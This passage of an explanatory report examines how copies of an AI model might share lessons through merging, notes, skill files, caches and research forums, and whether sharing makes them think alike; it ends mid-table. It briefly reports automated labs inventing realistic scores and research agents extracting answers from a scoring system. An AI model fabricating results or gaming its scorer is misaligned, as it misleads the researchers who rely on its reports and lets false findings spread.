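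Merging would be the fastest way to combine the agents. At the speed of the fastest transfer described earlier, collecting 1,000 models of a trillion weights each would take about 22 minutes, and collecting ten would take 13 seconds. The merging arithmetic would take very little time by comparison, and testing would take most of the remaining time.

Distillation takes longer. Xiaomi claims that its method matches the teachers' best performance with less than a fiftieth of the computing that a traditional training pipeline uses. That figure can hardly include the computing used to train the teachers, since they went through such training themselves. If training the specialists took all the laboratory's chips for a month, a fiftieth of that would be about 14 hours. Distillation would then add little to the total computing, but it would be too slow to spread every new lesson within an hour.

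The laboratory could avoid combining models by training a single model on everyone's data. He et al. estimate that this takes about as much computation as training the specialists separately. It generally gave better results than merging on the trained tasks when those tasks didn't conflict and the data were well balanced, but merging preserved more of the base model's other abilities.

The comparison is less clear for reinforcement learning. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, and said that this balanced the skills and avoided forgetting. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with distillation, which it says avoids the losses common in mixed training. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives similar reasons for distilling four specialists into a very small model, saying that training on all the subjects at once produces competing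 updates that must be reconciled, and that training on them one after another makes the result depend on the order. These are developers' explanations of their own choices, and a controlled comparison using the same amount of computing would be stronger evidence.

Separate training makes most sense when the skills need different training methods or are ready at different times. When the lessons are on the same subject, the laboratory should probably pool the agents' records instead. A failure that each agent has encountered only once barely changes any agent's weights, and a merge would mix those small changes with everything else the agents have learned.

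## Can copies pass on skills without retraining?

If each agent has encountered a failure only once, the laboratory may do better not to update the weights. An agent can write down what it learned, save it as a file of instructions or a program, or share part of its internal state. Another copy can use any of these without a training run.

### How a lesson gets from one agent to the next

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system for reusing written lessons. When an agent receives a task, a program searches a store of past tasks for the most similar one and adds the notes from that task to the agent's instructions. The agent must consider at each step whether to use them. When it finishes, the same model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then writes up to three notes, each with a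 title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The notes explain what worked after a success, or what to avoid after a failure. The program adds them to the store, which starts out empty.

The agent that found the corrupted data might leave a note titled "Check the batches before changing the settings". Each task in these tests starts a new session, so the copy that reads a note is never the one that wrote it. The tests therefore measure sharing between copies, even though the tasks arrive one at a time.

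WebArena gives agents 684 tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, including for two older methods that store raw records or reusable routines.

| Model | No memory | Raw records | Routines | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

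The lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on software repair from 54.0% to 57.4%. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may gain more or less.

The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but the results hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. Adding notes from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

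A laboratory can also give several copies the same task and have the model compare their attempts before it writes the notes. Doing this with five attempts per task raised Flash's overall score from 48.8% to 51.8%.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single handbook that every session reads. One call to the model attempts a task, a second looks for lessons in the attempt, and a third turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the handbook. Each entry has counters for how often agents found it helpful or harmful, and many agents can add entries at once. On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in apps such as email, the handbook raised an open DeepSeek model's average from 42.4% to 59.4%. The average still reached 57.2% when the system had no access to correct answers and used only signals such as whether the code ran.

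Separate entries matter because models are bad at rewriting long notes. In an older system that rewrote everything after each task, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes.

### Skill files and shared code

A skill file is a set of instructions for a type of task, often with scripts and reference material in the same folder. Anthropic introduced a standard format for these files in October 2025. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections and tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 professional tasks. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

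On three of these combinations, they also had the model write its own skills.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Written by the model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

This result is weaker evidence against model-written skills than it looks, because the model had to write them before anyone had attempted the task and was instructed not to solve it. The skills therefore drew on the model's prior knowledge rather than experience with the task. Some of the loss also had little to do with the skills' content. In a check of 12 records from Codex and Gemini CLI, ten showed no sign that the agent had opened the skills.

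*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that models wrote after reading records of real attempts. These skills improved results in 75% of the combinations of writing model, reading model and subject, but made them worse in 25%. The average gain was between two and three percentage points. Skills based only on failed attempts were consistently the worst. Our 1,000 agents should therefore record how they fixed a training run as well as how it failed.

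Repeated improvement may close the gap with human-written skills. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, an agent running GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% with the improved skills, 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with none. The improved skills were specific to each task, so this doesn't show that they would help with new tasks.

Agents can also share skills as code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, writes a short program for each new skill, tests it in the game and saves it to a library if it works. Later programs can call earlier ones, so the agent builds complicated skills from simple ones. The first agent's program for detecting corrupted batches could go into such a library. But a program only handles the cases its author planned for, and nobody has a program for choosing a promising experiment.

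### Handing over the internal state

When a language model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers called a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then uses those tokens' values. It saves both lists in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The cache is the model's working state after reading, and a laboratory can copy it.

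*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) passes this state between different models by converting one model's cache and blending it into the other's. The receiving model therefore gets more information than the first model's text would contain. The paper reports better results and greater efficiency than when the models exchange text.

Copies of one model can share a cache without converting it, but they also gain less from it, because identical weights produce the same cache from the same text. A copy that loads the first agent's complete cache is in the same state as if it had read the agent's full record. Loading the cache saves reading time and avoids the detail lost in a summary, but the copy learns nothing it couldn't have learned from the full record.

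It is also much larger than text. Its size is

2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens

Suppose a model has 60 layers, with 1,024 two-byte numbers in each key and each value. The cache for the agent's 200,000-token record then takes up about 49 gigabytes, while the record itself takes up less than a megabyte.

*Cartridges* (2025) makes the cache smaller by training it. The model generates and answers questions about a long text, and training adjusts a small cache until the model answers with it much as it would with the whole text in context. The model's weights don't change. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports compression of 10 to 100 times, which would reduce the 49 gigabytes to between 0.5 and 5. Several of these caches can be joined, so an agent could load one on chip faults and another on data faults. The caches also worked better than storing the same material in a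 LoRA adapter, on both familiar and new kinds of task.

However, a cache is computed for one set of weights. Each time the laboratory updates its model, it would have to rebuild its stored caches or check that they still work, whereas written notes would remain usable.

### How the routes compare with retraining

| | Notes and skill files | Shared code | Stored caches | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
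| Speed | Minutes | Minutes, plus testing | Seconds to copy, longer to compress | Hours or days |
| Cost | Cheap to write, but every session pays to read them | Cheap to run | Saves reading but uses a lot of memory | High at first, then nothing extra per use |
| How much it holds | A huge library, of which a copy can read a little at a time | A huge library | What fits in the context, or more if compressed | The most |
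| Use on new tasks | Good for general methods | Only the cases it covers | Probably similar to the text it came from | Potentially the best, with enough varied practice |
| Can people read and correct it? | Yes | Yes, and they can test it | No, but they can correct the source text | No |

Learning through text takes far fewer attempts to produce a gain than reinforcement learning does. Zhang and colleagues built their AppWorld handbook from 357 attempts in about 2 hours 40 minutes. Tencent's maths model, described earlier, needed more than 100,000 responses to reach its target through reinforcement learning. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is very large. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning relies on pass or fail results, which contain little information.

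Agents have to pay to read a handbook in every session, though, while a skill in the weights would add no reading cost. If 1,000 agents each start ten sessions a day and read a 20,000-token handbook every time, they read 200 million tokens a day. Saving the handbook's cache avoids most of this work. In a test with GPT-5.1, the agents' software reused 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the bill for input by 82.6%. At that discount, the 200 million tokens would cost as much as about 35 million at full price.

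Short notes add little to an agent's token use. In Ouyang and colleagues' system, judging each attempt and writing notes took about 3,700 tokens per task, but the agents finished in fewer steps, which saved about 1,500. Total token use rose by only 4.3%.

It is less clear which route works better on new tasks. In the CLaaS experiment described earlier, weight updates carried over better than context did, but that was a single adversarial task. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested notes in *Memory Transfer Learning* by giving coding agents lessons taken only from other kinds of programming. GPT-5-mini's average score rose from 52.3% to 56.0% with general advice, but only to 53.4% with raw records of commands. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the files first and testing a change before submitting it, while only 5.5% came from specific problem-solving strategies.

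One of the six tests covered machine-learning research tasks, and the score on it rose from 66.7% to 75.0%. All the reported scores on that test are consistent with it having 12 tasks. If so, the improvement amounts to one more task solved.

### Where notes fail

A larger library has more useful notes but makes the right one harder to find. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially as agents had to choose which skills to load and find the relevant ones among many, even when the right skills were available. Smarter searching doesn't necessarily help. Kim and colleagues had a model rank the notes or rewrite them for the task, and both methods did worse than taking the notes with the most similar text.

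Giving the agent more notes, or longer ones, can also reduce the benefit. On the shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that notes from one past task raised Flash's success rate from 39.0% to 49.7%, but notes from four raised it only to 44.4%. In Li and colleagues' tests, compact skills added 19 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7.

Wrong notes do more damage when agents trust them. In one SkillsBench task, the model had wrongly written that a 3D scan used millimetres and had included a script to convert the units. Agents in two later sessions ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, although they did everything else correctly. Notes also go out of date when software changes, so an agent that copies old commands may copy an error.

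People may not be able to spot bad notes by reading them. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, standing in for a human reviewer, which of two skills would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. When the two skills differed by at least five points in practice, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so the skill that read better usually performed worse. Accuracy rose to 73.8% when the reviewer looked for three features: an explanation of how things fail, specific actions to take, and a list of risky actions to avoid. A laboratory should therefore test its notes on real tasks, which removes some of their speed advantage over retraining.

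Updating the notes without such tests can erase the lessons that made them worth sharing, such as one agent's surprising discovery. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had models rewrite skills 30 times with no task or feedback. Items that the models would have written anyway survived 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for items that only the original author had supplied.

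Finally, an agent can read about a skill and still be unable to use it. Human-written skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, perhaps because the science tasks depended more on procedures the models hadn't seen. The weakest model in those tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained just 4.1 points overall. Notes seem to work best when an agent can do a task but lacks a particular procedure or warning. An agent with poor research taste could easily store advice such as "choose experiments that could prove you wrong", but it might not recognise such an experiment.

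### Is this more than a company wiki?

Companies already have manuals, wikis and code libraries. One could argue that copies of one model still have an advantage because they read faster than people and all understand a note in the same way.

Copies can take in written guidance much faster than people can. A 20,000-token handbook is about 15,000 words, which takes a person an hour to read at 250 words a minute. A thousand employees would need 1,000 hours to read it, and many would never open it. A model can read it in seconds, and the laboratory can ensure that every copy does. But a copy with fixed weights has to load the handbook again in each new session, whereas a person remembers some of it the next day.

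There is only weak evidence that copies understand each other's notes better than notes from a different model. Kim and colleagues gave three models either their own notes or another model's, then measured their average scores on three coding tests.

| Model reading the notes | No notes | Another model's notes | Its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 or 52.8 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 51.1 |
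| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

GPT-5-mini has two figures because it was tested with notes from both of the other models. Each model did best, or tied for best, with its own notes, but its lead was never more than 2.5 points.

Other results show no advantage. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, skills that a model wrote from its own records raised its score by an average of 2.4 points, while skills that other models wrote from the same records raised it by 2.6. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) used one mid-sized model to build a set of notes and gave them unchanged to other models. On one test, the notes helped every model, and the strongest scored higher than the model that had produced them. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that skills based on several models' experience reached 73.1% accuracy, against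 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on a single model's. For written lessons, varied experience may matter more than whether the models read them the same way.

Written notes are therefore an improvement in degree, though it could be a large one over today's companies, because agents can record everything they do and read the results in seconds. But the comparison set out at the start was with 1,000 researchers of equal ability and speed who can read each other's notes. That group could keep the same handbook and code library, so these would raise the output of both groups without giving the copies much of a lead. Only the copies could use the stored caches, and between identical copies these mainly save reading time.

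## Do AI agents that share findings do better research?

A shared handbook helps agents with online shopping and software repairs, but research is a different kind of work, and only a few experiments have tested whether sharing helps with it. In these experiments, the agents share papers, findings and code, as people can, but are not trained on each other's experience.

### Laboratories that read each other's papers

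In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave automated laboratories an archive where they could post and search for papers. Each laboratory is a team of agents, with roles such as PhD student and professor, that takes a project from the first reading to the finished paper. The laboratories looked for ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, that would raise its score on 500 maths problems. Before each project, a laboratory read five papers from the archive and five from the ordinary research literature.

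| Set-up | Papers written | Cost | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no new technique | — | — | 70.2% |
| One laboratory, no access to its earlier papers | 40 | — | 73.8% |
| One laboratory, reading its own earlier papers | 40 | $92 | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories, reading each other's papers too | 120 | $280 | 79.8% |

The archive made the most difference to a laboratory working alone, which gained 4.4 points (22 problems) from reading its own papers. But this gain came from remembering earlier work, which a human researcher can do without an archive, rather than from sharing findings.

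Three laboratories do three times the work of one, so comparing them with a single laboratory mixes the effect of sharing with the effect of extra work. A fairer comparison is with three more runs of the single laboratory, which averaged 77.4%, while the three laboratories that shared averaged 78.7%. If every laboratory wrote 40 papers, sharing between laboratories added about 1.3 points, or six to seven of the 500 problems. Some of that gain may be luck, since the laboratories used those same problems to pick their best techniques.

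Sharing had a larger effect on speed. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If seven is the count per laboratory, the three had written about 21 papers in total, so they did roughly the same work in a third of the time. They still duplicated some ideas, because a laboratory could read another's paper only after the project behind it was finished.

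The laboratories also made up results. When code failed, the repair program sometimes deleted the actual method or printed random scores that looked realistic. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output behind every score they reported. Without such checks, invented results would spread through an archive as quickly as real ones.

### A forum for automated researchers

Anthropic has tried larger teams on harder problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. They measured success as

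(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible student's score − weak teacher's score)

where the best possible student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which posted findings to a forum and uploaded their code for the others, reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

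Wen and colleagues report no run in which the nine agents worked without the forum, so we don't know how much of this came from sharing findings there. During development, they found that agents did best when they could browse copies of every finding in their own workspace, and worse when they had to search a remote database, because a search only finds what an agent thinks to look for.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train faults out of small models, with one chip and about 30 minutes of training for each method. The agents could see each other's results and code on a forum. Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one it closed. The score combined several tests, and a method had to improve on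 every test to score above zero.

For one fault, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), Chen and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the set-up removed. Each figure is the best score among a group's first 150 methods, so the groups used similar amounts of computing for training.

| What the five agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, literature review and internet | 23.3% |
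| Literature review and internet, no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |
| Forum and literature review, no internet | 29.4% |

Taken at face value, the forum made the improvement about a third larger. But the agents also did 6.1 points better without the internet than with it, a difference as large as the forum's apparent effect, and losing web access is unlikely to help that much. Chen and colleagues ran each version once, and say that repeated runs of the same version differed by more than the gaps in the table. The test is therefore weak evidence that sharing helps, and it can't be used to estimate by how much.

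### Ten thousand agents and one training problem

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far, a simulated research community in which some ten thousand agents have done research. A few hundred lead agents compete for computing time by writing proposals. Three AI judges score the proposals, and the winners direct groups of about a hundred agents. The agents share their results through papers, a library and occasional conferences.

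The person in charge asked them to improve pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. Many laboratories settled on "growth", which means building a large model from a smaller trained one. One found a small gain but couldn't say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. A laboratory with no part in that work then rebuilt the training pipeline and reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing, including what the small model used. Others tested the claim and did not all agree, and no outsiders have reviewed the papers.

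Here one laboratory's open question became another's experiment, which is much of the purpose of sharing in science. Human laboratories do this too, though, and Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their community with unorganised agents on the same budget. They cite a small precedent, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which 16 agents connected by reviews and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents with equal resources.

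Open access to everyone's work also caused a mistake. One agent looked through the jobs running on the shared chips, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the numbers.

### When more agents get in the way

Better-controlled studies exist for ordinary tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team got the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member got fewer. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers, while in another they discussed the task.

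| Task | Separate agents, compared with one agent | Agents that talked, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −41.5% |

Teams of agents that talked to each other did better on all four tasks than teams whose agents worked separately. However, the separate teams were a weak baseline, because the program that joined their agents' answers never compared those answers or took a vote.

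Whether several agents do better than one depends on whether the work can be divided. In financial analysis, several agents can follow different leads at once. To craft a wall in Minecraft, though, an agent looks up the recipe, then moves the blocks, then crafts the wall. One team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, and this split used up steps on messages about things any agent could see.

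Research includes both kinds of work, since ten agents can test ten ideas at once, but the steps of a single experiment have to be done in order. Of the six tasks in the study, the closest to research were software repair and a set of command-line tasks that included some model training. On software repair, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than one agent. On the command-line tasks, agents working separately did 2% better than one agent, and agents under a coordinator did 19% worse.

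Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Most research ideas fail, so teams might still help in research. But the formula behind the finding explains only 37% of the variation in their results, and nobody fitted it to research.

Adding agents can also become expensive. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Brooks described the same coordination overhead among programmers. It may be smaller in research, where agents can often work for hours before they need to talk. Alignment is also a concern. Anthropic summarises another of its studies as finding that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

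### Do agents only take the easy gains?

Even if sharing makes a group faster, the group may run out of things it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that quickly pick all the apples within reach and can't touch the rest. Let h be the share of apples within the robots' reach, x_H and x_A the spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A how fast each finds apples. Then

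apples left = h·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only humans can reach.

Suppose only agents are working and 30% of the possible improvements are within their reach. With a budget that makes r_A·x_A equal to 1, they find 19% of all the improvements. If sharing doubles r_A by saving them from repeating each other's failures, they find 26% with the same budget. A tenfold increase in r_A gets them to 30%, the most they can find. Notes and forums mostly affect r_A. Training on pooled experience might raise h by giving agents skills they lacked, but none of the experiments above tested this.

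Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes mainly from efforts to train small language models faster. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days improving a program that trains such a model. The agent tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and cut the training time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes, but most were adjustments to settings.

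The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows what people achieve by sharing code. Over 77 records, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average cut of about 4% per record. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. These came later, when records were harder to set, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems.

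Cunningham and Shetty give two rough estimates of what an agent from March 2026 could add to a well-studied problem, one equivalent to a week of professional work and the other to about a month. Either way, they argue, running the agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already made the easy improvements. A better model can make harder improvements, and a human discovery can make new ones achievable.

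In AgentRxiv, laboratories that shared findings progressed much faster at first but finished with only slightly higher scores, as would happen if every laboratory was approaching the same ceiling. Progress also levelled off when Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 72 billion weights. The best score was 4.2 after two hours, 20.2 after a day and 38.7 by the third day. The agents then made 112 more submissions over 80 hours without improving on that score.

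The strongest evidence on the other side is that Wen and colleagues' agents scored 0.97, which seems high if they found only easy improvements. But the human score of 0.23 came from a week of tuning existing methods, so we don't know how high people could have scored. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

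Agents may be weaker when they have no score to improve. Cunningham and Shetty report that Karpathy found agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas. If the problem is poor judgement, copies that share it are unlikely to correct it by reading each other's notes.

### Why research is a hard case

Agents doing research get little feedback to share, and they get it slowly. Karpathy's agent waited about five minutes for each result, and Chen and colleagues' agents waited about half an hour. Both projects used small models so that the agents could try many ideas. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do worse at improving the pretraining of large models, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. Each result may also carry little information. If Karpathy's agent had recorded only which changes it kept, its 700 experiments would have yielded at most about 130 bits, not much more than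 Hinton's estimate for a single sentence. Its logs would contain more.

Success is also hard to score. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a team worked to protect a model from hidden instructions and could see its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. On a forum, this method would have spread to every agent as the best one available. Wen and colleagues' agents found a way to extract correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

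Much research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI safety research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so a body of automated work could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Sharing findings makes such errors more harmful because other agents build on them. But it could also expose them if some agents are assigned to repeat others' work, as in Asaria and colleagues' community.

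Research taste is the most important skill for choosing experiments, and pooled training might give copies an advantage over people in developing it. Scientists mostly publish what worked, but agents record every failed idea and bad setting by default. Wen and colleagues suggest using these logs to train later agents. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, which is close to teaching taste directly. Both ideas are still proposals.

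Suppose teaching a model taste takes 100,000 attempts, about as many as Tencent's model needed for competition maths. If each attempt were an experiment that took half an hour on one chip, the experiments would take 50,000 chip-hours, or about two days on 1,000 chips. If each took 1,000 chip-hours, the same chips would need more than 11 years. A laboratory would therefore have to teach taste on small experiments and hope that it carried over to large ones. There is reason to doubt that it would, since the idea that gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4 had worked well on small models.

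Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste. If only the final result counts, trying many different ideas may work as well as choosing good ones. This is plausible when testing an idea takes half an hour on one chip, but much less so when it takes a month and a large share of the laboratory's computing, because then the choice of experiment determines most of what the laboratory learns.

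### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the number of agents and whether they share. Chen and colleagues switched sharing off, but only for a team of five. Schmidgall and Moor increased the number of laboratories from one to three. Trammell's proposed experiment would test larger and larger groups of agents.

At each size, say 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, one group would work in isolation and a second would share papers and code. A third would also train on everyone's experience, with the cost of training taken out of its budget. The gap between the second group and the third is what would separate AI copies from human-like researchers. If the chips grew in proportion to the agents, the results would give the parallelization penalty for each kind of sharing:

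λ = log(speed of N agents / speed of one agent) / log N

If ten isolated agents worked four times as fast as one, λ would be 0.60. If sharing made them five times as fast as one, λ would be 0.70. If both values held for larger groups, 1,000 agents would count as 126 researchers with sharing, compared with 63 without it.

Trammell warns that such an experiment has to distinguish between the losses from working in parallel and the growing difficulty of each further gain. One way is to measure how long each group takes to reach the same target. AgentRxiv allows this comparison, since three laboratories needed seven papers each to reach a score that took one laboratory 23. This gives a λ of about 1.08, which would mean no penalty for working in parallel, but the estimate comes from a single target and a single run of each set-up.

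Repeating the runs makes the experiment expensive. If the standard deviation between runs is as large as the effect of sharing, each group needs about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 per agent-hour for chips and model use together. At that price, 16 two-day runs would cost about $84,000 with five agents and about $17 million with 1,000.

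## Does sharing make the copies think alike?

The groups that share might not always do better in such an experiment. Research is partly a search, which usually goes better when people look in different places. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots. If they also read the same notes and train on the same experience, they may keep testing the same few ideas and missing the same mistakes.

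Trammell considers this a severe limitation of today's AI teams. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, were as smart as Einstein, the copies' biases would be highly correlated. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who spent years defending the theory's use of chance against Einstein's objections.

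Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If all ten make the same attempt, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 10%. The average number of successful agents is one in both cases, so correlation wouldn't reduce the average output of ten agents doing ten separate jobs. Correlation matters in research because the laboratory needs each discovery only once.

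Real copies fall somewhere in between. If c is the chance that all n copies make the same attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt works, the group succeeds with probability

c·p + (1 − c)·(1 − (1 − p)^n)

| Chance that all copies make the same attempt | 10 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | practically 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 91% |
| 50% | 38% | 55% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, 1,000 copies do slightly worse than eight independent researchers would, and adding more copies barely helps. A large group can therefore lose more from thinking alike than a small one can.

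### How similar are models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 open-ended questions taken from real conversations, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

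Using different models didn't make the answers much more varied. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

However, answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they would score well above 0.2 even if they expressed different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers that the original team had given them. Pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

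Neither team has a reliable measure of how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

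For research, counting ideas is more useful than scoring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a train or a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, so this result is close to a worst case.

A large group can still find such rare ideas. If each copy has a 1% chance of proposing an idea, at least one of 1,000 copies will almost certainly propose it, even if 800 of them propose the same obvious one. Similar thinking wastes effort in this case, but the idea isn't lost as long as someone follows it up. But an idea that only one copy in a million would propose has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a group of 1,000.

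Many of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several options, and 26 of the 37 different metaphors appeared only in those lists. A laboratory might therefore get more variety by asking one agent for twenty approaches and giving each to a different copy than by asking each of twenty copies for its best idea.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice tests and asked how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

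| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree on those too. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Pairs from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. Two related versions of Meta's Llama chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Our 1,000 agents start from identical weights, so they are at least as closely related as those two.

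More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But if the pattern is real, AI systems that are better at research would also make more of the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for agents to check each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Suppose 10% of an agent's conclusions are wrong and a second agent checks them. If the second agent makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, about 1% of all conclusions will be wrong and still pass the check. If it repeats 60% of the first agent's mistakes, that figure rises to 6%.

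### When groups share too quickly

These measurements are of models that had not shared anything with each other. Research on groups shows what sharing can add to the problem.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated the effect in 2007, using a model in which less successful agents copy more successful ones. They reported in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* that on complex problems, networks that spread information faster did better in the short run but worse in the long run. If the possible solutions are a landscape in which height represents quality, an easy problem has one hill, so everyone should follow whoever is highest. A complex problem has many hills, and if everyone rushes to the first good one, nobody is left to find a higher one.

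Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the idea on 144 students, who played a computer game in groups of six. They combined ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate routes, A and B. After three discoveries on a route, a group could progress only by combining the third ingredient from A with the third from B.

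In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 turns. The other groups consisted of three pairs, and each pair worked alone for 36 turns before its members began making short visits to other pairs.

| | Everyone connected | Three pairs, with later visits |
|---|---|---|
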